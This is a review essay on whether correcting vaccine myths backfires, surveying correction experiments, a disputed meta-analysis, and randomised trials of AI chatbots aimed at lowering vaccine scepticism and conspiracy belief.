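The first experiment found a small but statistically significant backfire, but people who were asked directly whether the false claims were true gave nearly the same answers as people who had never seen them (4.39 and 4.38). The second experiment, with larger groups, found no difference. In the third, corrections helped readers who could concentrate, even though the myths were new to them, and the benefit was about as large as the harm in the first experiment. Corrections had no effect when readers could not concentrate. Taken together, the results suggest that a bare "FALSE" does very little after a week, although in the second experiment it worked well immediately, when the average score was 3.65.

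Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) followed up a separate report of the same effect in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. In 2021 Autry and Duarte had found that denying a detail nobody had mentioned, such as that a car was blue, made readers more likely to rely on it. The effect was no longer statistically significant in their second experiment, which used a wider range of stories. Prike and colleagues suspected that the effect arose because the denials were odd. People do not normally say that a car was not blue unless somebody had reason to think it was, so a reader might reasonably wonder what prompted the remark.

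They therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would seem natural. In one, a Tokyo football club drops its star player and the chairman says that a failed drug test was not the reason. Participants who had read no earlier suggestion of drugs then answered questions about the story. In the first experiment, 276 people answered in their own words, and the denials did not reliably increase mentions of the cause they denied. In the second, 604 people used rating scales. Those who answered immediately believed the denied causes less than they did in stories with no denial, by about half a standard deviation. Among those who answered a week later, the denials made no difference.

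The third experiment produced a backfire on one of two measures. Prike and colleagues chose denials that readers had reason to doubt, including one from a city spokesperson who said that building a stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. When 276 people explained the events in their own words, they mentioned the denied causes more often if they had read these denials. One participant reasoned that since officials said it was not the sports arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena". Yet the same people's answers on rating scales showed no increase in belief.

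The rating scales are probably a better guide than the count of mentions, which can hardly fall because almost nobody mentions the stadium unprompted. Still, the participant's reasoning was sensible, because a self-serving denial from an official can be evidence that there is something to deny. Prike and colleagues think this kind of backfire may be perfectly rational. It depends on distrust of the speaker and has little to do with familiarity with the claim. A parent who already believes that health officials hide vaccine injuries might reason the same way, although that parent would rarely be hearing the claim for the first time.

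### A weak effect and a harmful one

The claim that corrections do not work often rests on a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) by Chan and Albarracín, which covered false claims about science, including vaccines and climate change. The original version combined 205 effects from 60,861 people and found an average of d = 0.19 (d is a difference measured in standard deviations). Chan and Albarracín later found coding mistakes. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) give the newer figures in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*: 245 effects from 75 studies, an average of d = 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Because the interval includes zero, Chan and Albarracín conclude in their abstract that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful.

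That average, however, pools two different quantities, so it does not measure how far corrections lower belief. To see how the quantities differ, suppose people who have never heard a vaccine myth rate its truth at 20 out of 100. People who read an article promoting it rate it at 60, and people who read the article and then a correction rate it at 45.

Correction effect = 60 − 45 = 15

Persistence effect = 45 − 20 = 25

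Pooled average = (15 − 25) / 2 = −5

The correction effect is the amount of belief that the correction removed, and the persistence effect is the amount that the article added and the correction failed to remove. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effect a minus sign, averaged it with the correction effect, and called the result the debunking effect. (They used standard deviations and weighted the studies, but the logic is the same.) A score of zero therefore means that the correction removed about half of the belief that the article had added. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this method to judging a diet by averaging the pounds lost with the pounds not lost, the latter counted as negative. A dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five would score zero, as if the diet had done nothing.

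A negative debunking effect would not signal backfire in the sense used for the vaccine experiments, although Chan and Albarracín (2025) write in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that it would. In the example, the effect is −5, yet the correction lowered belief by 15 points. The correction would have backfired only if people who read it had finished above 60.

Whether corrections do harm depends only on the correction effect, which Chan and Albarracín estimate at d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be a fall of about ten points. Simmons analysed the same data with a different statistical model and got 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. On average, corrections clearly lower false belief, but a good deal of it remains afterwards. Butler and colleagues, who include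 Ecker and Swire-Thompson, reach the same conclusion. They estimate that 35% of the papers that cite the meta-analysis use it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same 52 papers and found only six that did so.

Chan and Albarracín pooled the results because only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, and they wanted as many results as possible for their main aim, finding out what makes corrections more or less successful. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish failed corrections, so 0.39 is probably too high. Studies of persistence showed the opposite gap, and the pooled results looked more balanced. But two biases can cancel out in a chart without making the average any easier to interpret. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang re-ran the original data and code and confirmed the main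 results, which supports the calculations but doesn't settle whether pooling was appropriate.

In the meta-analysis, corrections did better when they were detailed and when readers already knew something about the subject, and worse when the subject was politically polarised. The finding about detail fits the 2023 vaccine experiment, in which pairing myths with facts worked and labels alone did not. Vaccines have become polarised in some countries, so corrections there may do less than the average suggests. But these comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and Simmons warns against taking any average from such a varied collection at face value.

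A correction effect of 0.39 shows that corrections do not generally backfire. They could still do so among people with strong doubts about vaccines, and the effect does not measure whether anyone gets vaccinated.

### How myths survive corrections that work

Many myths persist even if corrections lower false belief. In 2015, long after the official reports on Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. The idea of backfire may have become popular partly because it seemed to explain this persistence, but Nyhan thinks more mundane explanations fit better.

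The effects of corrections fade, and most people who hold a false belief never read one. People also keep repeating the myth, so someone may read one fact-check a year but hear the false claim every week from a politician or broadcaster they trust. Nyhan therefore wants more effort put into discouraging prominent people from making false claims and finding trusted figures within a group who will contradict those claims.

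*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them. It cites research in which fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and other research in which rude corrections worked as well as polite ones. Corrections on social media were equally effective whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or from another user. This is mildly encouraging for AI assistants, although a note attached to a post is very different from a conversation in which a parent can explain their worries and ask for more information.

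## The case that conversations with AI lower vaccine scepticism

People who think conversations with AI can lower vaccine scepticism argue that many corrections have done little because they didn't address the doubts people actually had, which an AI assistant can do. The first evidence came from a 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, and researchers have since tested chatbots on vaccines in several randomised trials. In most of these trials, people became more favourable towards vaccination, at least for a while, but the chatbots seldom did better than good written material.

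### Arguing with people about their own conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have held that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as certainty or control. If so, even good evidence should fail to persuade believers, much as the worldview account of backfire predicts. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that believers had rarely heard a good answer to their specific reasons for believing.

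In the first study, in January 2024, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which the participants rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded people who named no genuine conspiracy theory, people who rated theirs below 50, and people whose theory the model had summarised wrongly.

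They then assigned 60% of the remaining participants at random to discuss their theory with the model. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. For the first group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to give the theory up. Its opening message answered the reasons the participant had written down, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words. Participants rated the same sentence again after three rounds, then ten days and two months later.

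Because participants were chosen for their high ratings, those ratings could have fallen through regression to the mean alone, so the control group matters. Average belief fell by about 1% in the control group and by 21% among people who had discussed their theory. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points. Of those who discussed their theory, 27.4% finished below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A second study, which used slightly different questions, found a difference of 12.3 points. The two studies included 2,190 believers.

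In the first study, belief hardly changed between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two months later. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but a difference of 12.7 points remained when the researchers assumed that all of these people had returned to their original belief.

On average, the conversations did not backfire among the most committed believers, though a few individuals may have become more convinced. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), a smaller fall than among others. People with little trust in institutions or in AI also moved less. Costello and colleagues then used a statistical method to find combinations of traits associated with larger or smaller responses. The estimated effect ranged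 from a fall of about 7 points in the least responsive group to about 21 in the most responsive.

People's intentions changed along with their beliefs. In the second study, people who had discussed their theory became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in protesting in support of it did not reliably fall, but few had wanted to do so beforehand.

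A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

Belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19, the topic closest to vaccines, fell 11.8 points relative to the control group. This result is encouraging, but most vaccine sceptics are not conspiracy theorists. Costello and colleagues did not test people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups, and they think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

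### Vaccine sceptics and a fact sheet

The nearest equivalent for vaccines is the trial in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*. In it, 743 vaccine sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet that debunked common myths. The conversation lowered participants' confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse COVID vaccines by 4.3%. The fact sheet lowered each by less than 1.9%.

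These effects are modest next to the 21% for conspiracy theories, perhaps partly because of who responded. ChatGPT had the most effect on people who were concerned about how well vaccines work, and little effect on people who mistrusted institutions. Trial results can address doubts about effectiveness, but someone who thinks the regulators are corrupt has a reason to discount those results, and three rounds of conversation may not be enough to change that.

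Both the fact sheet group and the conversation group agreed less with misinformation about COVID vaccines afterwards, by more than 6%, but neither became less sceptical about vaccines in general. As earlier research would suggest, the fact sheet weakened belief in the myths but barely changed intentions. The conversation did a little more, although its effect on refusal had diminished a month later.

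In the 2014 experiment on MMR, doubtful parents believed the myth less but became less willing to vaccinate. In this trial, belief in misinformation fell and willingness rose. The trial was also better able than the 2014 study to detect harm among sceptics, because all 743 participants were sceptical and the researchers split them into two groups instead of five. It would very likely have detected a drop in willingness as large as the one in 2014.

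One weakness is that the trial had no group that read nothing, so it could compare ChatGPT only with the fact sheet. The researchers had picked people for their scepticism, so regression to the mean may account for some of the fall in both groups. But it should have affected both about equally, so it would not explain why ChatGPT did better.

Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, found that people who talked to ChatGPT about flu vaccination had fewer misconceptions afterwards and supported it more. Flu was the second vaccine for which Nyhan and Reifler had reported that corrections backfired. Before ChatGPT, Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, tested a scripted dialogue on British adults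 who were neutral or opposed to the vaccines. Participants picked questions and read the answers, and their attitudes and intentions improved about as much as in a similar earlier French study.

### Parents and the HPV vaccine

The largest trial concerns the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. In October 2025, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 Americans who either had unvaccinated children of eligible age or did not yet have children. All had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to persuade them, some read a CDC brochure, and a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

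The conversation raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.73 points more than the control conversation did, and daughters by 7.72 points more. The brochure's gains were 8.04 and 5.51 points. The conversation's lead of about two points could easily be due to chance.

An earlier, smaller version of this work, by Xu and colleagues, was more favourable to the chatbot. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the earlier version the conversation beat the CDC brochure by 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. But parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while the conversations lasted twelve minutes on average. The extra time spent on the subject might well have contributed to the difference, regardless of what the chatbot said.

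The average may hide differences in how people responded. In the October 2025 trial, the conversation was more likely than the brochure to produce increases of more than 30 points. Its average lead for sons was only 1.7 points, which could be produced by just one person in twenty gaining an extra 34 points. Perhaps the conversation changes a few minds dramatically but works no better than the brochure for most people. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs confirming. The large increases also don't show how many people had large decreases, which would matter most for backfire.

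Dropout is a more serious worry, because people annoyed by the message may close the survey, and they are probably the most likely to show a backfire. The dropout rate was 11.9% in the conversation group, 14.2% in the brochure group and 5.1% in the control group. The results held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original intention.

That assumption is rather kind, since the people who left might have turned against the vaccine. To see how much harm the dropouts could conceal, take the gain for sons and ask how far the 11.9% would have had to fall to cancel the gain among the 88.1% who stayed:

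(0.881 × 9.73) / 0.119 ≈ 72 points

Nobody in the trial started at 75 or above, so an average fall of 72 points is impossible in practice. Dropout therefore can't turn the overall result into a backfire, though it could hide a backfire among a few per cent of participants.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) then published the full results of their own trial in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. The trial gave the written material a fairer chance. It ran between March and May 2025 with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, each with a child of eligible age who had not received the HPV vaccine or whose vaccination status was unknown. One group received no message. A second spent at least three minutes on HPV material from their own country's health authorities. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes,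 one with the model in its usual style and the other with it in a chattier style that kept replies to three sentences. The model was given the reason against the vaccine that each parent had rated most important.

The researchers first asked parents about their intentions in a separate survey, at least a week before the trial, to make it harder for parents to adjust their answers to please them.

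Immediately afterwards, intentions to vaccinate were higher in all three groups than among parents who received no message. The official material had the largest effect (d = 0.53), followed by the usual chatbot (0.48) and the chattier one (0.33). ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a summary for doctors, puts the effect of the official material at 13.5 points out of 100 and that of the chattier chatbot about 5 points lower.

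After 15 days, small effects remained for the official material (0.18) and the more conversational chatbot (0.11), but not for the usual chatbot. After 45 days, only the parents who had read the official material were still more willing than those who had received nothing, by 5.9 points. None of the messages led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated or to click on a link for booking an appointment.

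Nobody knows why the effect of a page of text lasted longer than that of a conversation. One possible reason is that many parents were in effect reading a long leaflet, since they wrote 63 words on average while the usual chatbot wrote more than 800. Another is that the official material covered the whole subject in about 600 words, whereas a conversation that starts from a parent's main objection may never reach the reasons for having the vaccine.

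Still, the comparison probably makes the leaflet look more effective than it would be outside the trial. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) quotes Sehgal as unsure whether hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on the CDC's page, as the trial required them to. In the team's earlier report, which covered 930 of the parents, people spent 70 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the official material, although both had the same minimum time. If a chatbot holds the attention of parents who would give up on a leaflet, it could do more good in practice than this trial suggests.

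In the earlier report, parents' intentions to vaccinate were lower after conversations in which the model spent more time on evidence and safety concerns, even after adjusting for their starting intentions. Readers could mistake this for a backfire, but parents who are set against the vaccine will raise more safety concerns, which the model then has to discuss. Sehgal and colleagues therefore warn against reading the correlation as cause and effect. In the trial's random comparison, the usual chatbot raised parents' intentions and reduced the importance they gave to their reasons for refusing.

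This effect faded, whereas conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months. The difference may be due to what the researchers measured. Someone who has seen why a claim is wrong may not need to think about it again, but a parent who intends to get a child vaccinated has to remember and act on that intention during weeks of other things to do.

### From intention to vaccination

Three trials in China and Hong Kong gave people a chatbot to use for longer than a single sitting, and two of them recorded whether anyone got vaccinated. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, by Hou and colleagues, reports on the largest of the three. They assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to two groups. Parents of girls in half the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 for two weeks. Parents of girls in the other classes received only the usual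 local promotion of the vaccine.

In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the other (0.1%) had received the vaccine. The chatbot had a larger effect on the earlier step of consulting a health professional about the vaccine, which 49.1% of its group did, compared with 17.6% of the others. Two weeks is a short time to arrange an injection, and most families had to pay for it themselves, at about $48 to $183 a dose. The version parents preferred was also in short supply.

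The trial provides less evidence about sceptics. About three-quarters of the parents were already willing to vaccinate, and those who used the chatbot mostly had practical or factual questions, above all about side effects. The typical session lasted three minutes. The chatbot seems to have prompted these parents, who were already vaguely willing, to make a phone call. The researchers also sent regular reminders about the chatbot, which may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds, and the control group got nothing comparable.

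A careless reading of this trial would find the 2014 pattern in it. Parents in the chatbot group became better at spotting false rumours about the vaccine, yet the share willing to vaccinate fell from 74.3% to 70.9%. The control group shows why this isn't a backfire:

(70.9 − 74.3) − (68.1 − 72.1) = −3.4 + 4.0 = 0.6

Willingness fell slightly more among parents who had no chatbot, which leaves a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the chatbot's favour, far too small to mean anything. Hou and colleagues also compared the effect on vaccination across regions, incomes, levels of education and several other characteristics, and every comparison they could make favoured the chatbot. They did not break the results down by parents' initial willingness, so a bad reaction among the unwilling quarter could have gone unnoticed.

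The better evidence on uptake comes from Hong Kong. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* describes a trial among 374 people aged 65 or over, for whom vaccination against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia, is free. Half used a chatbot that combined AI answers to their questions with prepared messages suited to how ready each person was to have the vaccine. The others received standard material from a chatbot that could not answer questions. Both groups had four monthly sessions. Berdugo and Pan (2025), summarising the trial for doctors, report that 29.4% of the first group and 18.7% of the second said they had been vaccinated.

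That is about one extra vaccination for every nine people, compared with a standard chatbot rather than with no intervention. The tailored messages may have contributed as much as the AI, because the standard chatbot had neither. The participants had not got round to having a free vaccine, and the trial did not select them for scepticism.

The other Hong Kong trial did recruit doubters. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) enrolled 177 adults who had either refused COVID vaccines or accepted them because a government, school or employer required it. For five weeks, about half took an online course with a chatbot called Auricle. Auricle used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing. The others received weekly links to government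 websites.

On a hesitancy scale from 10 to 50, where a higher score means less hesitancy, the Auricle group rose from 30.3 to 31.9 while the other group stayed at 31.2. The difference was not statistically significant. Readiness to have a vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.7 to 4.5 with Auricle and from 2.4 to 3.1 without it, but the difference was no longer reliable three months later and had almost disappeared after six. The trial did not measure uptake. In interviews, some of those who remained hesitant said that the worst of the pandemic was over and they no longer saw the need. Correcting a myth would hardly have changed their minds, since their reason was not based on one.

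This trial is poorly suited to detecting backfire. The researchers removed what they call the top 30% of outliers before their main analysis, and these could have included people who had turned sharply against vaccines. They report that an analysis of everyone with complete data supported the same conclusions, but that analysis also leaves out people who quit.

Older research gives little reason to expect that information alone will raise vaccination rates. A 2024 meta-analysis, also co-written by Albarracín, combined 88 trials with more than 1.6 million participants in 17 countries. Sehgal and colleagues report that neither providing information nor correcting misinformation had a detectable effect on the share of people vaccinated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Albarracín works, quotes the conclusion that correcting misinformation "does not ensure health behaviors like vaccination",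 and stresses better access to vaccines instead. This emphasis fits the Chinese trial, where cost and supply were obstacles to getting vaccinated after a consultation. The lack of a detectable effect is also mild evidence against backfire, since corrections that often put people off would have lowered vaccination rates.

### The one trial that reported harm

Only one of the chatbot trials reported that some groups had become less favourable to vaccines. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID vaccine chatbots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore between February and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The participants were adults responsible for children or older relatives who were unvaccinated or had delayed vaccination. Some used a chatbot for a week and the rest did not.

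Among parents in Hong Kong, 26% of chatbot users became less willing to have their child vaccinated, compared with 12% of non-users. In Singapore, 29% of parents who used the chatbot lost confidence in the vaccines' safety, compared with 10% of non-users. In Thailand, parents mostly benefited from the chatbot, and far fewer users than non-users lost confidence in the vaccines' effectiveness.

The results for the Thai parents also come closest to repeating the 2014 result. In a model that adjusted for the parents' characteristics, chatbot users were more likely to gain confidence that the vaccines were important and effective, but less likely to become more willing to vaccinate their child (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.96). The raw numbers are much less striking. Willingness fell for six of the 69 chatbot users and three of the 65 other parents, and rose for 30% and 35%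 respectively. A simple comparison of the two groups found no significant difference.

There are good reasons to give these harms little weight. Lee and colleagues found two harms in 34 such simple comparisons for their main outcomes, and chance alone would make one or two of those comparisons look significant at the 5% level. They had also lost touch with 1,280 of their 2,045 participants and analysed only 748, so each result depends on who stayed. They also write that among Thais answering for older relatives, more chatbot users lost confidence that vaccines prevent severe illness, but their own figures are 12% for users and 21% for the rest.

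The trial is still a useful warning, even though its chatbots were less capable than current assistants, because an average across all three places could have hidden a bad result in one of them.

### Whether the trials could have detected a backfire

The table sets the vaccine trials side by side. The comparison in the fourth column matters a great deal, because a conversation with AI can outperform no message much more easily than it can outperform a good leaflet.

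| Trial | Sample | System | Compared with | Outcome | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* | 743 vaccine-sceptical people | ChatGPT | Fact sheet | Intention to refuse COVID vaccines down 4.3%, against less than 1.9% | One month; gain in intention smaller |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | 7,368 Americans with intentions below 75 out of 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | CDC brochure; unrelated conversation | Intention up 9.7 points (sons) and 7.7 (daughters) over unrelated conversation; no clear lead over brochure | Straight afterwards |
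| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in three countries | GPT-4o | Official material; no message | Intention up at first, but no more than with official material; uptake unchanged | 45 days; chatbots' gains gone |
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents in China | Chatbot built on GPT-4 | Usual promotion | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% | Two weeks |
| *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* | 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong | Prepared messages with AI answers | Standard chatbot | 29.4% vaccinated, against 18.7% | After four monthly sessions |
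| *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* | 177 hesitant adults in Hong Kong | Auricle, with an online course | Links to government websites | No clear effect on hesitancy; readiness up | Six months; gain in readiness gone |
| Lee and colleagues | 748 adults in three Asian locations | COVID vaccine chatbots of 2022 | No chatbot | Mixed, with harm in some groups | One week |

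The trials that selected reluctant people are the most informative about backfire, because nearly the whole sample is doubtful and researchers don't have to search for a small doubtful subgroup. The parents in Sehgal's trial began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 27 out of 100. They were much more reluctant than the hesitant people for whom correction supposedly backfired in 2014, but the chatbots still raised their intentions to vaccinate on average.

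However, low starting scores can hide a backfire. A parent who starts at 0 cannot go any lower, even if the conversation annoys them. The average starting score in Sehgal's trial was 27, so many parents must have started near the bottom of the scale, where a fall would not show. Measures of general attitudes leave more room to fall, and in that trial parents' scores on a general scale of vaccine hesitancy did not get worse. Sehgal and colleagues also found no sign that parents who distrusted health agencies or AI reacted differently, but they say their trial was too small to test this properly.

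The chatbots also did more than correct false claims. In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues gave the autism correction and the description of the diseases to different parents to measure each one's effect separately. A chatbot instructed to promote the HPV vaccine will answer a worry about side effects and then explain that the vaccine prevents cancer. If the answer about side effects made some parents less willing to vaccinate and the part about cancer made them more willing, the trial would measure only the net effect. That is the right measure for deciding whether to offer parents such a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant that a parent asks only whether MMR causes autism, which none of these trials tested.

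## The case that the greater risk is which answers sceptics seek and receive

In most of the trials described so far, researchers chose the assistant, wrote its instructions and paid people to read its replies. Sceptics at home make their own choices, so some people think backfire is the wrong thing to worry about. A sceptic's beliefs can harden without any correction backfiring if the sceptic asks only questions with agreeable answers, finds an assistant that agrees with the myth, or closes the window when an assistant disagrees.

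Nothing in the trials contradicts this view. There is good evidence that people lean towards answers they like, but much weaker evidence that current assistants give such answers about vaccines.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Psychologists have studied selective exposure since the 1950s, usually by asking people for an opinion and letting them choose from a list of articles, half of which support it. In a 1961 experiment, mothers said whether they thought genes or upbringing mattered more to a child's development, and overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that agreed with them. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the research on such choices and found a moderate preference for agreeable information (d = 0.36). Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side close to one time in three.

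The preference was stronger among people who held their view with conviction or connected it to their values, as many committed opponents of vaccines do. It was also stronger among people with little confidence in their view, perhaps because they doubted they could answer the other side. It reversed when the opposing information was useful for a goal people had. People preparing for a debate, for instance, want to know their opponents' arguments. A parent with an appointment next week may also want an accurate answer more than a pleasant one.

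Hart and colleagues also found that the preference was weaker when people had just read something supporting their view. In a 1981 experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, and some then read arguments for or against their decision. Those who read arguments against it were keener to pick further articles that supported it. If vaccine sceptics behave in the same way, a correction could lower their belief at first but also prompt them to look for reassurance elsewhere. A questionnaire at the end of the conversation would be too early to measure the effect of that searching. But in trials that included another questionnaire after a month or more, the gains lasted or faded and scepticism did not rise on average, so any such searching didn't outweigh the conversation's effect.

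Parents choose what to read about vaccines in much the same way. Meppelink, Smit and colleagues (2019), in *I was right about vaccination*, showed 480 Dutch parents of young children what looked like the results of an internet search. Five headlines favoured childhood vaccination and five opposed it, and parents picked the five they most wanted to read. For each extra point on an 11-point scale of confidence in vaccines, they picked 0.32 more favourable headlines. To see how much this matters, compare a parent one standard deviation below the average with one who is the same distance above it. They are 3.26 points apart:

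0.32 × 3.26 ≈ 1.0

The doubtful parent would therefore choose about one more hostile article out of five than the confident parent. This is a real bias, but the doubtful parent would still choose two favourable articles. The parents then read two short texts, one for vaccination and one against, and found the one that matched their beliefs more credible, useful and convincing.

Higher health literacy, which the researchers measured with questions about an ice cream nutrition label, made the bias in choosing headlines worse, possibly because a reader has to understand a headline to see which side it is on. However, 87% of these parents had followed the Dutch vaccination programme, so the experiment provides little evidence about firm opponents, whose choices may be more one-sided.

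Worried people may look for reassurance rather than confirmation of their worries. *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people choose health information, found that suggesting a threat to people's health made them lean towards reassuring material, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. The researchers call this conclusion tentative. If it is right, a parent who has just read a frightening story about vaccines may be hoping to hear that it is false.

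### How the question shapes the answer

People can also get a one-sided answer without wanting one. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with nearly 10,000 participants, on how people word their searches. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a query to find out more. Those who suspected it was healthy tended to ask about benefits, and those who suspected it was unhealthy tended to ask about risks. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they already believed.

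Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a query matters by randomly assigning 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups still finished about half a standard deviation apart in their views of nuclear energy. The gaps were similar for future gas prices and crime rates. In a separate study using Google, letting people do a second search of their own did not weaken the link between their beliefs before and after searching.

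Changing the assistant's instructions worked better. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got answers from a version told to be as relevant as possible, and half from a version told to cover several perspectives. The broader answers gave people a more positive view of ageing and were rated as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

None of the 21 studies was about vaccines, and Leung and Urminsky warn that their findings may not extend to strong views that people resist changing. Caffeine also differs from the vaccine question because it has both benefits and risks, so a query about either has a true answer. MMR does not cause autism, so an accurate assistant should say so however the parent words the question. Giving equal space to both sides would make the answer worse.

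Wording probably matters more when a question has a true but partial answer. A parent who asks only about the side effects of MMR could get an accurate list, from a sore arm and fever to the occasional seizure, with nothing about what measles does. The parent might then be less willing to vaccinate, as the nervous readers of the CDC's flu leaflet may have been. This would not be a correction backfiring, because the parent had made no false claim.

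### Choosing whether to see a fact-check

People can also ask for a verdict and then ignore it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, and a third could click a button to reveal it. The assessments came from GPT-3.5, an early model, which rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and two as uncertain. It rated only three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

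Seeing ChatGPT's assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 percentage points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure about them. A vague answer about a vaccine myth might therefore do harm too. A fourth group, which read fact-checks written by humans, improved by 18 points, but the researchers recruited that group a year later, and its fact-checks always opened with a clear verdict.

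People who clicked to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline it correctly called false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't click. This gap may not mean the corrections backfired, because participants chose whether to click. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many who clicked had already made up their minds and wanted to see whether the AI agreed with them.

Another result from the same experiment supports this explanation. People who had the button used it for about 54% of headlines. If reading the assessments had caused the 29-point gap, belief in false headlines across the whole group should have risen by roughly:

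0.54 × 29 ≈ 16 points

If the assessments had raised belief in false headlines by that much, the group would have become much worse at telling true from false, because belief in true headlines was hardly any higher among those who clicked. But the group's score differed from the control group's by only 0.3 points. So the assessments didn't create the false beliefs; people who already believed the headlines asked for a verdict, got an accurate one and mostly kept believing them.

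### What assistants say about vaccines now

GPT-3.5 did poorly partly because the headlines described events too recent to be in its training data. Most vaccine myths are old and have well-known answers, and current assistants handle them much better.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. By October 2026, the state had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year. ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine and said the best available evidence shows that it does not cause autism.

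The testers then tried to get help with refusing the vaccine. When they asked how to justify not vaccinating to a doctor, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that such a practice might not sign exemptions. When they asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate real adverse effects from retracted findings, but listed no papers. A sceptic could easily take that for evasion, since the vaccine has some rare side effects that an assistant could describe honestly.

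The answer about autism is notable because official American advice had changed. In November 2025 the CDC reworded its page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. An assistant that simply repeated the CDC would have told parents the same thing. Eleven months later, ChatGPT still cited the CDC for the vaccination schedule but had not adopted the agency's new position on autism. One informal test of one assistant can't show whether the rewording has affected other answers.

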